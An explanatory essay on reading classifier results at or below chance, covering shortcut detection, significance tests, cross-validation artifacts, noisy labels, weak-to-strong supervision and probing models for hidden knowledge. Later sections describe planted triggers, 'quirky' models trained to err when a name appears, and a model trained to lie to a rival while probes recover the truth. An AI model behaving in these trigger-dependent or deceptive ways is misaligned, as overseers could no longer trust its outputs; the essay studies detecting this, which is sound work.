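A good classifier scores at chance when the test labels are unrelated to its task. Filippova and Ebert (2022) used this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, where they planted a shortcut in a set of film reviews by inserting two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the training reviews. The order of the two words determined the label of each review that contained both, whatever it said about the film. Other reviews contained only one of the words and kept their original labels, so neither word was informative alone.

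They then put both words into every test review and labelled the reviews by the order of the two words. A BERT model trained on the altered data scored 100%. A similar model trained on the original reviews scored at chance, because it had learned to classify sentiment and the test labels now depended only on the order of the planted words.

The comparison shows that the first model used the planted words, since an otherwise similar model without that training couldn't predict the labels. Filippova and Ebert could therefore use the planted words as a known answer to grade *salience methods*, which score how much each word contributed to a prediction. One method always ranked the two planted words at the top. For another, only 31% of the top-ranked words were planted.

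### One answer for everything

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model to detect fake news in Urdu. In the training data, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model scored 92.9% on held-out articles from the same dataset and 50.1% on a second dataset. It labeled 13,350 of the second dataset's 13,388 articles fake, although only about half were.

Length could explain this, because both real and fake articles in the second dataset averaged at least 160 words. A model that associated longer articles with fake news would label nearly all of them fake. A model trained instead on the second dataset, where length was uninformative, scored 77.3% on the first.

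The counts prove that the model gave nearly constant answers, but not that length was the cause. The typical article in the training set was short, so a minority of very long fakes probably accounts for much of the difference in average length. Cutting every training and test article to 50 words lowered the same-distribution score by less than a point. The two datasets also come from different sources. A direct test would be to shorten the articles in the second dataset to about 35 words and see whether the model's answers change.

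Haroon also reports a "macro F1" of 0.005 for this test, which looks far worse than guessing but matches the F1 score for real articles alone. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, and should be about 0.33 when a model gives almost always the same answer on balanced data. The number of times the model gave each answer is easier to interpret.

### Two rules learned equally well

A score of 50% can also mean that a model has learned both the true rule and a false one. Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem came from the same false rule. Krestnikov measured how each model divided its probability between the two solutions.

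The correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8% of that probability, depending on the size of the model. This apparent slight preference for the false rule may be at least partly due to length, because the wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. An early draft of the study instead attributed it to the false rule's simpler text. When both solutions had the same length, the correct one got 46.7% to 49.3%. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, it got 49.3% to 50.7%.

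These models had learned something from both kinds of solution. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The largest of the original models, trained on equal numbers of both kinds, also answered about 36% of new problems correctly.

An even split doesn't always give a score of 50%. With a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution scored 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

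### The right baseline for unequal classes

Suppose that a tenth of the shop's messages are complaints. Here is how three programs that ignore the messages would score:

| Program | Accuracy | Accuracy on complaints | Accuracy on other messages | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers "complaint" at random a tenth of the time | 82% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
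| Never answers "complaint" | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A classifier with 85% accuracy would therefore do worse than always choosing the larger class. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* uses the larger class's share as its baseline, which here would be 90%. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) describes *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 50% for any program that ignores the messages.

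The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. When every message is short, the shop's classifier is slightly less accurate than the constant answer. But its balanced accuracy is 63%, so its answers contain information about complaints.

### How far from 50% is far enough

Small tests often give scores well away from 50% by luck. If a classifier guesses on n cases with c equally common categories, the probability that it gets at least z right is

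P(z) = Σ (n choose i)·(1/c)^i·(1 − 1/c)^(n − i), summed from i = z to n

This formula gives a threshold that guessing will rarely exceed. For 200 cases and two categories, accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level, 58% at 0.01 and 61% at 0.001, according to Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025) in *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*. For 80 cases, *From pronounced to imagined* gives a threshold of 58.75% at the 0.05 level. For 20 cases, the threshold is 70%, so a classifier must get at least 15 right.

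With two categories, the thresholds are symmetrical around 50%. On 200 conflict cases, accuracy below 44% is evidence that the classifier does worse than guessing. The shop's classifier scored 26%, far below that threshold.

Testing several classifiers or subgroups requires a stricter threshold. The *HD-EEG* study had 300 trials per comparison, and its threshold rose from 55.7% to 58.4% when the researchers corrected for 14 comparisons.

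The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the shop made its 200 conflict cases by editing each of 20 messages in ten ways, the classifier may treat all ten versions of a message alike. The effective sample size is then closer to 20 than 200.

### Cross-validation and permutation tests

The binomial formula suits a finished classifier tested on fresh, independent cases. Researchers with little data often use *cross-validation* instead. They divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The training sets overlap, so the test results aren't independent, and *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* warns against applying binomial tests to them.

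*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* shows that a binomial test can either understate or overstate significance. In simulated data with no effect to find, a test at the 0.05 level should give a false alarm about 50 times in 1,000. In one case, a binomial test that counted each of 15 test blocks once gave no false alarms. When the researchers tested each block ten times and counted every repetition as a new case, the binomial test greatly overstated the significance.

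A *permutation test* avoids the binomial assumption. The developers shuffle the labels, rerun the whole procedure and record the accuracy, then repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 1% of the shuffled runs do as well as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. This can take a lot of computing, so *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* used a permutation test for only one of its analyses, which had few enough combinations of tasks to make the test practical.

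Each shuffled run of a permutation test has to repeat every step that used the labels. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues generated 160 cases of pure noise with 20,000 features each. When they used all the cases to choose features before training and testing a classifier, it scored 91%. When they chose features from the training cases alone, it scored between 45% and 56%. A permutation test that included the faulty selection step would expose the problem, because the classifier would also score about 91% on shuffled labels.

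Trying many methods on little data has a similar effect. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, used brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard combinations of settings. With all 12 sessions, scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four, some reached 71%.

### Failing to beat chance

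If the shop has only 20 conflict cases and the classifier gets 10 right, the exact binomial 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 27% to 73%. The classifier might follow either length or the intended rule most of the time. With 100 right out of 200, the interval is 43% to 57%.

A result may fail to differ significantly from chance simply because the test is small. If a classifier's true accuracy on conflict cases is 65%, it will get the 15 out of 20 right answers needed for a significant result only about a quarter of the time. To show that a classifier performs at chance, developers should decide before testing how close to 50% its accuracy must be, then check that the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that range. For a range of 45% to 55%, they need about 400 cases even if exactly half the answers are right.

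Mari and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a person's brain activity whether a picture showed pain or was neutral, and tested them on second sessions with 27 people. For pictures of scenes, the average accuracy was 50.3%, because the classifier answered "pain" for most scenes of both kinds. It recognised 87% of the pain scenes, and since the two classes were about equally common, it must have recognised only about 14% of the neutral ones.

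For pictures of faces, the average accuracy was 52.8%, and the classifier recognised only 24% of the pain faces. Mari and colleagues call this accuracy "significantly lower than chance", although it is above 50%. They had compared the average for all 27 people with 57.3%, the level a single person's result must exceed to be significant. The accuracies had a standard deviation of about 4 points across people, so the average has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The average was more than three standard errors above 50%, which suggests the classifier had detected a weak signal.

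The classifier's scores also contained a weak signal for the scenes that its accuracy did not reflect. The classifier scores a random pain trial higher than a random neutral trial about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier with no information. This percentage, the *AUC*, does not depend on the score threshold the classifier uses to choose between its two answers.

### Reliably below chance

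If a classifier scores well below chance on a large test, its outputs contain information about the answer, because its errors are predictable. On the shop's conflict cases, the cause is a shortcut that predicts the wrong answer. Li's two-signal classifier likewise fell to 35% accuracy when the correlation behind its shortcut reversed.

Reversing the answers of the shop's classifier would raise its accuracy on conflict cases to 74% but lower it to 3% on agreeing cases. A simpler mistake, such as a file in which 1 means "other message" instead of "complaint", makes accuracy low in all four cells, and reversing the answers fixes it.

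The scoring method can also lower results. In another of Krestnikov's conditions, the wrong solutions contained random errors, and he compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all possible wrong ones. The smallest model gave the correct solution only 18.6%, although 50% would have matched the training data. On a related set of problems, a model of that size trained only on correct solutions gave them just 64.1%. Small models spread some probability over wrong answers that weren't in their training data, so a low figure doesn't show that they favor errors.

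Cross-validation can itself produce scores below chance. Suppose the shop has 50 complaints and 50 other messages, and its classifier always predicts whichever label is more common in its training data, regardless of the message. In *leave-one-out* cross-validation, each test set is a single message, and the classifier is trained on the rest. When the developers leave out a complaint, 49 complaints and 50 other messages remain, so the classifier predicts "other". When they leave out one of the other messages, it predicts "complaint". It is wrong every time and scores 0%.

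*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the general mechanism behind below-chance accuracy. Leaving out one of N cases shifts the average training label by 1/(N − 1), always away from the label of the case left out. A method that finds nothing useful in the messages and predicts from that average will therefore tend to score below chance.

### Anti-learning

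On some datasets, several kinds of learner do worse than guessing on cases left out of training. This is called *anti-learning*. Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020) explain it in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets* with the exclusive-or rule, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The two inputs give four cases. If we leave out the case where both are true, the simple rule "at least one input is true" fits the other three but gets the fourth wrong. Whichever case we leave out, some simple rule fits the other three and gets that one wrong.

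They built two larger datasets of 256 cases each by combining exclusive-or rules, and a third from a mathematical table with similar properties. Naive Bayes, a method that weighs each input separately, scored 0% on all three under leave-one-out testing, although its accuracy on the training data was always above 50%. The cause is similar to that in the example with 50 complaints. No single input predicts the answer in the full data, but removing a case makes each of its input values slightly rarer in that case's class, so the method favours the other class.

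Roadknight and colleagues point out that reversing the classifier's answers would give 100% accuracy, and say that a reversed model is the best available for some real medical data. For these artificial datasets, the 100% results from removing one case from a balanced set. Anyone who reverses a classifier because of a low cross-validated score should test the reversed version on new data.

### A design that doesn't fit the analysis

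Careful balancing can cause scores below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a researcher measures brain activity under two conditions, A and B, in four sessions. A comes first in two sessions and B comes first in the other two, so that order can't favour either condition. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the measurement is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second. Over the four sessions, A and B both average 15, and an ordinary statistical test correctly finds no difference.

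Now the researcher cross-validates by leaving out one session at a time. When an AB session is left out, one AB session and two BA sessions remain. In these, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the session left out, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens with every other session, so the accuracy is 0%.

Leaving out two sessions at a time, one of each order, gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random for each session gives 50% on average, but any single experiment with four sessions would give 0%, 75% or 100%.

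Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on data where the right result is known. In their example, they replaced the brain measurements with the trial number, 1 or 2. The accuracy was again 0%, which suggested that trial order was the cause. An ordinary statistical test on the participants' reaction times, which also depended only on order, would not have revealed the problem. The shop can similarly run its whole procedure on word counts alone, on the source of each message, and on random numbers.

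They also list binomial tests among the known causes of puzzling results. When applied to cross-validated accuracy, these tests can produce too many significant results, both below and above chance.

### What to check next

| Result | Possible causes | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% on a balanced four-cell test | A shortcut, a constant answer or random answers | Accuracy in each cell |
| About 100% in one conflict cell and 0% in the other | A constant answer, or a rule that combines length and complaint | The agreeing cells and the count of each answer |
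| About 50% in both conflict cells, high in the agreeing cells | Both rules with equal weight, or different rules for different topics | Log-odds and scores by topic |
| About 50% in all four cells | Memorisation, a third rule, random answers or labels that measure something else | Training and held-out accuracy, then agreement with other rules and labels |
| An average of 50% over several training runs | Runs that follow different rules | The score of each run |
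| 50% on a small test | Almost anything | The 95% interval, then more cases |
| High accuracy with unequal classes | A constant answer | Balanced accuracy |
| Below chance on conflict cases only | A shortcut | Agreement with the rival rule |
| Below chance in all four cells | Reversed label codes | A few labels, read by hand |
| Below chance in cross-validation only | Leave-one-out bias, anti-learning or a design that doesn't fit the analysis | New test data, and the same analysis on known inputs |
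| "Significantly below chance" but close to 50% | The wrong threshold or a misapplied binomial test | The baseline used, then a permutation test |

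## When the labels come from a fallible person or model

So far, all the labels in the shop's data have been correct. Suppose instead that a temporary worker labelled the messages and got 20% of them wrong. A classifier that copies the worker exactly will repeat those mistakes and agree with every label. It will therefore score higher against the labels than a classifier that follows the intended rule, which gets every message right but agrees with only 80% of the labels. Developers who choose the classifier that agrees more with the labels will choose the worse one.

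### What agreement with imperfect labels measures

The rival rule is now "whatever the worker would answer", and the conflict cases are the mislabelled messages. The formulas for scoring a classifier against two rules still apply, so the classifier's accuracy is higher than its agreement with the worker whenever it gets more than half of the mislabelled messages right.

With labels that are 80% correct, very different classifiers can have the same agreement:

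| Accuracy where the label is right | Accuracy where the label is wrong | Agreement with the labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| 75% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

But if 80% of the worker's labels are correct, a classifier that agrees with more than 80% of them must reproduce some of the worker's errors. If it agrees with 90% of the labels, at least 10% of the labels must be wrong ones that it matched, which is half of the worker's errors.

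### Random and systematic errors

If the worker's errors are slips unrelated to the content of the messages, the correct answer is still the most likely label for every kind of message. With enough data, a classifier that doesn't memorise individual messages can become more accurate than its labels.

If the worker instead makes systematic errors, such as marking short complaints as "other", a classifier that also learns those errors will score higher on the worker's held-out labels than one that follows only the intended rule. This is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. More labels from the same worker would only help the classifier copy the errors more precisely.

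*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of error. The researchers trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions, using two sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set came from weaker classifiers that used only some of the features, so the new classifiers could reproduce their errors. The researchers made the other set by flipping correct labels at random. Classifiers trained on the weaker classifiers' labels were hardly more accurate than those labels, while classifiers trained on the randomly flipped labels were much more accurate than theirs. When the researchers added random flips to one weaker classifier's labels, the new classifier was about as accurate as the labels had been before the flips.

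In another experiment, they flipped the labels of the longest inputs, the shortest inputs or random inputs. The overall error rate was always the same, but the results varied widely. Models learned the errors on the longest inputs much faster than they learned a weaker model's natural errors. With random flips, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

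These experiments were part of a larger study by OpenAI of a problem it expected to face. People may eventually have to supervise AI models more capable than themselves, and the labels they provide will contain errors. To imitate this situation, the researchers used a weak model to supervise a strong one. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the *student*) on those labels. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

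They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best score the student could reasonably reach. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the copy trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the errors in the labels cost it nothing.

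In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the supervisor scored 64.7% on science questions, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR was 46%. On yes/no reading questions, a student trained with one method scored 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%, so PGR was −11%.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between that weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels on language tasks. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, helped greatly on language tasks. For the smallest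 supervisor and largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

PGR doesn't show which errors the student copied, so the researchers also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. Students often agreed with their supervisors on more cases than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels.

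This may be because one model's errors are hard for another model to imitate. To test what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. They expect future models to be very good at imitating people, in which case their main results overstate how well human supervision would work.

### The misfit inequality

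Theoretical work explains some of these gains with an inequality:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

*Misfit* is the student's error measured against the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on the training. When ε is small, the student improves on its supervisor by at least roughly the misfit.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) introduced this kind of result for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is squared. For example, the supervisor's error might have two unrelated parts, with mean squares of 9 and 16, which add up to 25. If the student can represent the correct answers and the first part of the error, but nothing resembling the second, the closest it can get to the labels is the correct answers plus the first part. Its error is then 9 and its misfit to the labels is 16. These add up to the supervisor's error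 of 25 by Pythagoras' theorem, with 25 as the square of the triangle's longest side.

The original argument requires three things:

- The student ends up with the function closest to the supervisor's labels, among those it can represent. The further it is from that function, the larger ε can be.
- The student can represent the correct answers.
- The set of functions the student can represent is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.

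*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points out that the third condition can hold when developers train only a model's last linear layer, which is common practice. It generally fails when they train the whole network.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It also replaces the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both convexity and the assumption that the student can represent the correct answers. Its inequality concerns the average over random training runs, and it gives an explicit formula for ε, which is zero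 when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student.

A large misfit is not a good sign by itself, because a badly trained student also disagrees with its labels. In that case ε is large too, and the inequality guarantees nothing. The inequality is also about the loss, so it doesn't directly give the number of correct answers.

### Which errors students inherit

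In the numerical example, the student inherits the part of the error it can represent and filters out the rest. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar division in linear regression. The student inherits the supervisor's error one-to-one in the part of the problem it learns and suppresses the supervisor's noise elsewhere.

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a student trained on its labels will perform. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies linear students with squared error. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is higher when it can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. The shop's classifier can represent length, so it is likely to inherit any labelling error that depends on length.

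How long the student trains also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small neural network supervised by a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in language models, where the true accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies three conditions in earlier theories: early stopping, a student with greater capacity than its supervisor, and a student with heavier or different regularisation.

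The student may also correct errors because of what it learned before it saw the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that a pretrained model does this when the right concept gives it a simpler way to fit the labels than the supervisor's mistakes do. It cites an experiment in which extra unsupervised training on task-related text made students better at recovering the correct answers. By the same reasoning, students should copy mistakes that follow a simple pattern, as they did when the wrong labels were on the longest inputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at what each model knows that the other doesn't. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor at 70% if each is right about things the other gets wrong.

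*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) is the most relevant study for shortcuts. Its supervisor learns from data in which some combinations, such as water birds on land, are rare, and then labels a second set of examples for the student. In the paper's mathematical model, the student always outperforms the supervisor, given enough labels, if the rare combinations make up the same share of both sets. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may do worse than the supervisor even with unlimited labels.

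In experiments on each of four image datasets, students of a biased supervisor gained less when the second set was balanced than when it was as unbalanced as the first. This is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for shortcuts. A likely reason is that the supervisor is least reliable on the rare combinations, so a balanced set contains more of its errors. The shop therefore can't expect to remove a shortcut by collecting short complaints and having the same worker label them.

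### Quirky models

A classifier that repeats its labeller's errors may still compute the right answer internally. Checking this requires a model whose errors are known in advance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular systematic error when it contained "Bob".

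In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He accepts 46 + 31 = 87 and rejects 46 + 31 = 77. In another dataset, he decides whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by checking whether it is in the eastern hemisphere.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on prompts containing "Alice". In those prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model has learned to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. They tested the probes on prompts containing "Bob", where the two often differ. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUC of 1 means the probe perfectly follows the truth, and 0 means it perfectly follows Bob's answers.

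Probes on the models' middle layers mostly matched the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the models' output instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of data used to train them, a choice that required no labels for Bob's prompts.

They summarised the results with a version of PGR that uses AUC in place of accuracy. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUC, also measured against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of this gap. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

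Both percentages measure how much of the gap between the floor and the ceiling the probe recovered, not the share of questions it answered correctly. Both are also averages over very different datasets. On the harder test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap for the sentiment of reviews but only 40% for science questions. For questions about capital cities the figure was −103%, which is nearly meaningless because the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) were so close. Fine-tuning had also taught these models to give correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in a model trained only on flawed labels.

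### A probe for the truth or for the expected answer

A later experiment shows that a probe can fail badly when its training data contain no conflict cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and had them play a game in which they should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. After training with rewards, one model, Gemma-2-9B, gave the false answer in every rival conversation tested.

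A probe trained to predict the true bit from ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations. In ally conversations, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game requires, so the probe could equally be called a detector of the required answer. Scored that way on rival conversations, its AUC was 0.994. The low AUC therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, predicted the true bit from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000.

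The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the conflict cases may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Still, the result shows that an AUC near zero does not prove that the information is gone. The layer mattered, as it did in the quirky models, since the first probe also reached 1.000 at some earlier layers.

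Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. Jayabahu compared two Llama-3.1-8B probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### When probes and outputs disagree

Outside such experiments, nobody has trained the model to make a known error, and a disagreement between its output and a probe can have several causes. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, distinguished three:

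- *Confabulation*: the model confidently gives a wrong answer, while the probe is unsure.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's output on others.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers keep the quotation marks because they aren't claiming that the model intends to deceive.

They tested two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

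| Method | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | SciQ (science) | CREAK (factual claims) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements between the probe and the model occurred when one or both had low confidence. The probes' advantage came largely from better *calibration*, meaning their probabilities were closer to how often they were right. On SciQ, averaging the probe's and the model's predictions scored 1.9 percentage points higher than the probe alone, so each contained information that the other lacked.

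Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. The model's own answers to CREAK were no better than guessing, and the researchers think a better prompt might have changed the results considerably. The comparison also favoured the probes, which had training examples for each task while the models had none. After fine-tuning on the same kind of data, GPT2-XL beat its probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

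So a disagreement between probe and output doesn't reveal which one is right. Someone has to check the answers.

### Auditing a small set of labels

The shop can't afford to relabel everything, but it can have a manager check a few hundred messages against the written criteria. The manager shouldn't see the worker's label or the classifier's answer before deciding.

A random sample is inefficient when errors are rare. Suppose the worker labelled 10,000 messages, including 1,000 short ones that mention a fault, which the worker seems likely to get wrong. The manager checks 200 of these and finds 60 wrong labels, then checks 200 of the other 9,000 and finds 2. A random sample of 400 would have contained about 16 wrong labels.

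If the classifier reproduces 48 of the 60 errors, it copies about 80% of the worker's errors on short messages, with a 95% interval of 68% to 88%. If it reproduced 13 of 16 errors instead, the interval would be 57% to 93%.

Because the manager chose difficult messages, 62 errors out of 400 would overstate the overall error rate. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all messages gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. The manager could find errors that nobody suspected only in the second group.

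Good candidates for an audit include messages that are borderline under the written criteria, messages on which two labellers disagree, and messages that the worker had too little information to judge. Checking only the messages where the classifier disagrees with the label would miss every error that the classifier has copied from the worker.

Collecting more unlabelled messages can't replace having some correctly labelled ones. Li and Cai describe two situations with identical unlabelled data, where a student would do better than a given supervisor in one and worse in the other. They also prove that some correctly labelled cases can settle whether the student would do better, and that the number needed depends on how much is left undecided, not on the size of the student's representation. If nobody can judge the difficult messages reliably, the shop has to rely on indirect evidence.

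Audited labels can also improve training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a labelled dataset to train a small network to predict, from a supervisor model's activations, which of the supervisor's labels were correct. It then trained student models only on the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. With a supervisor that scored 43.1% on general-knowledge questions, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen labels, 80.9% when trained on the network's top-rated labels and 81.2% when trained on correct labels. The paper notes that simpler filters based on a model's confidence often keep confident errors. Its own filter worked less well when the task's format changed.

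A filter like this could discard most of the short complaints, because it is most likely to flag their labels as wrong. The shop would then be training mostly on cases where the rule and the shortcut agree again. It should count the messages left in each of the four cells and set aside some audited messages for testing the result, without using them to train either the filter or the classifier.

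## Checking a description against the classifier and against the world

After its tests, the shop might describe its classifier in one sentence: "It answers 'complaint' when the message is long." The developers can compare this description with the classifier's answers or with the truth about the messages. On the test set with 100 messages in each cell, the description matches the classifier on 85.5% of messages and the truth on 50%. The description is meant to predict the classifier's answers, including the wrong ones, so the 50% is not evidence against it.

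### Three disagreement rates

Call the intended rule R, the classifier f and the description h. Each of them assigns an answer to every message, so there are three disagreement rates to measure:

- D(f, R) is the share of messages on which the classifier and the intended rule differ. The classifier's *accuracy* is 1 − D(f, R).
- D(h, f) is the share on which the description and the classifier differ. The description's *fidelity* is 1 − D(h, f).
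- D(h, R) is the share on which the description and the intended rule differ. The description's own accuracy is 1 − D(h, R).

Measuring fidelity doesn't require labels. The developers can run the classifier and the description on a million unlabelled messages and count how often they agree, so a careless labeller can't affect the result. But because this doesn't check whether the messages are actually complaints, high fidelity is no evidence that the classifier finds complaints.

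The intended rule can also serve as a description of the classifier ("it recognises complaints"), and its fidelity then equals the classifier's accuracy. This description and the length description have equal fidelity on cases where they predict the same label, so only cases where their predictions conflict can show which is better.

### The triangle bounds

Any two of the three rates limit the third. If the description and the intended rule differ on a message, then the classifier must differ from at least one of them. D(h, R) is therefore at most D(h, f) + D(f, R). The same argument works for the other two pairs, and rearranging those inequalities gives a lower limit:

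|D(h, f) − D(f, R)| ≤ D(h, R) ≤ D(h, f) + D(f, R)

These are the *triangle bounds*, named after the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. All three rates must be measured on the same cases.

Suppose a classifier follows the length rule and gets 500 of 1,000 messages right. A description with 98% fidelity differs from the classifier on 20 messages. If the classifier is wrong on all 20, the description is right on them and scores 520. If the classifier is right on all 20, the description scores 480. The description's accuracy is therefore between 48% and 52%, about the same as a coin flip, but it is still an excellent description of the classifier because it predicts at least 480 of the classifier's 500 mistakes.

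A fidelity of 98% can be much weaker evidence for a description when the classifier is very accurate. If the classifier is right on 980 of the 1,000 messages, the intended rule matches it on those 980 and so has 98% fidelity as a description, even though it predicts none of the classifier's 20 mistakes.

When there are only two categories, the exact relation is

D(h, R) = D(h, f) + D(f, R) − 2m

where m is the share of cases on which the classifier is wrong and the description differs from it. On those cases the description must be right, since only one other answer exists. Developers who know the three rates can solve for m and find out how often the description "corrects" the classifier. With more categories the bounds still hold but this equation doesn't, because the classifier and the description can be wrong in different ways.

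### Fidelity and accuracy as rival goals

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* is an early example where all three rates are available. Their method, Trepan, describes a neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. It feeds the network real and made-up inputs and builds the tree from the network's outputs. The table also shows the range that the triangle bounds allow and the accuracy of trees that C4.5, a standard method, built directly from the data.

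| Task | Network's accuracy | Trepan tree's fidelity | Range for the tree's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | 78.6–90.4% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters (DNA where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 85.7% | 76.3–95.1% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 92.4% | 86.5–98.3% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 95.9% | 88.1–96.3% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

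For promoters, m is about 5.7%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of sequences, so the tree was right on roughly 60% of the network's mistakes. The tree also made new mistakes on about 8.7% of sequences.

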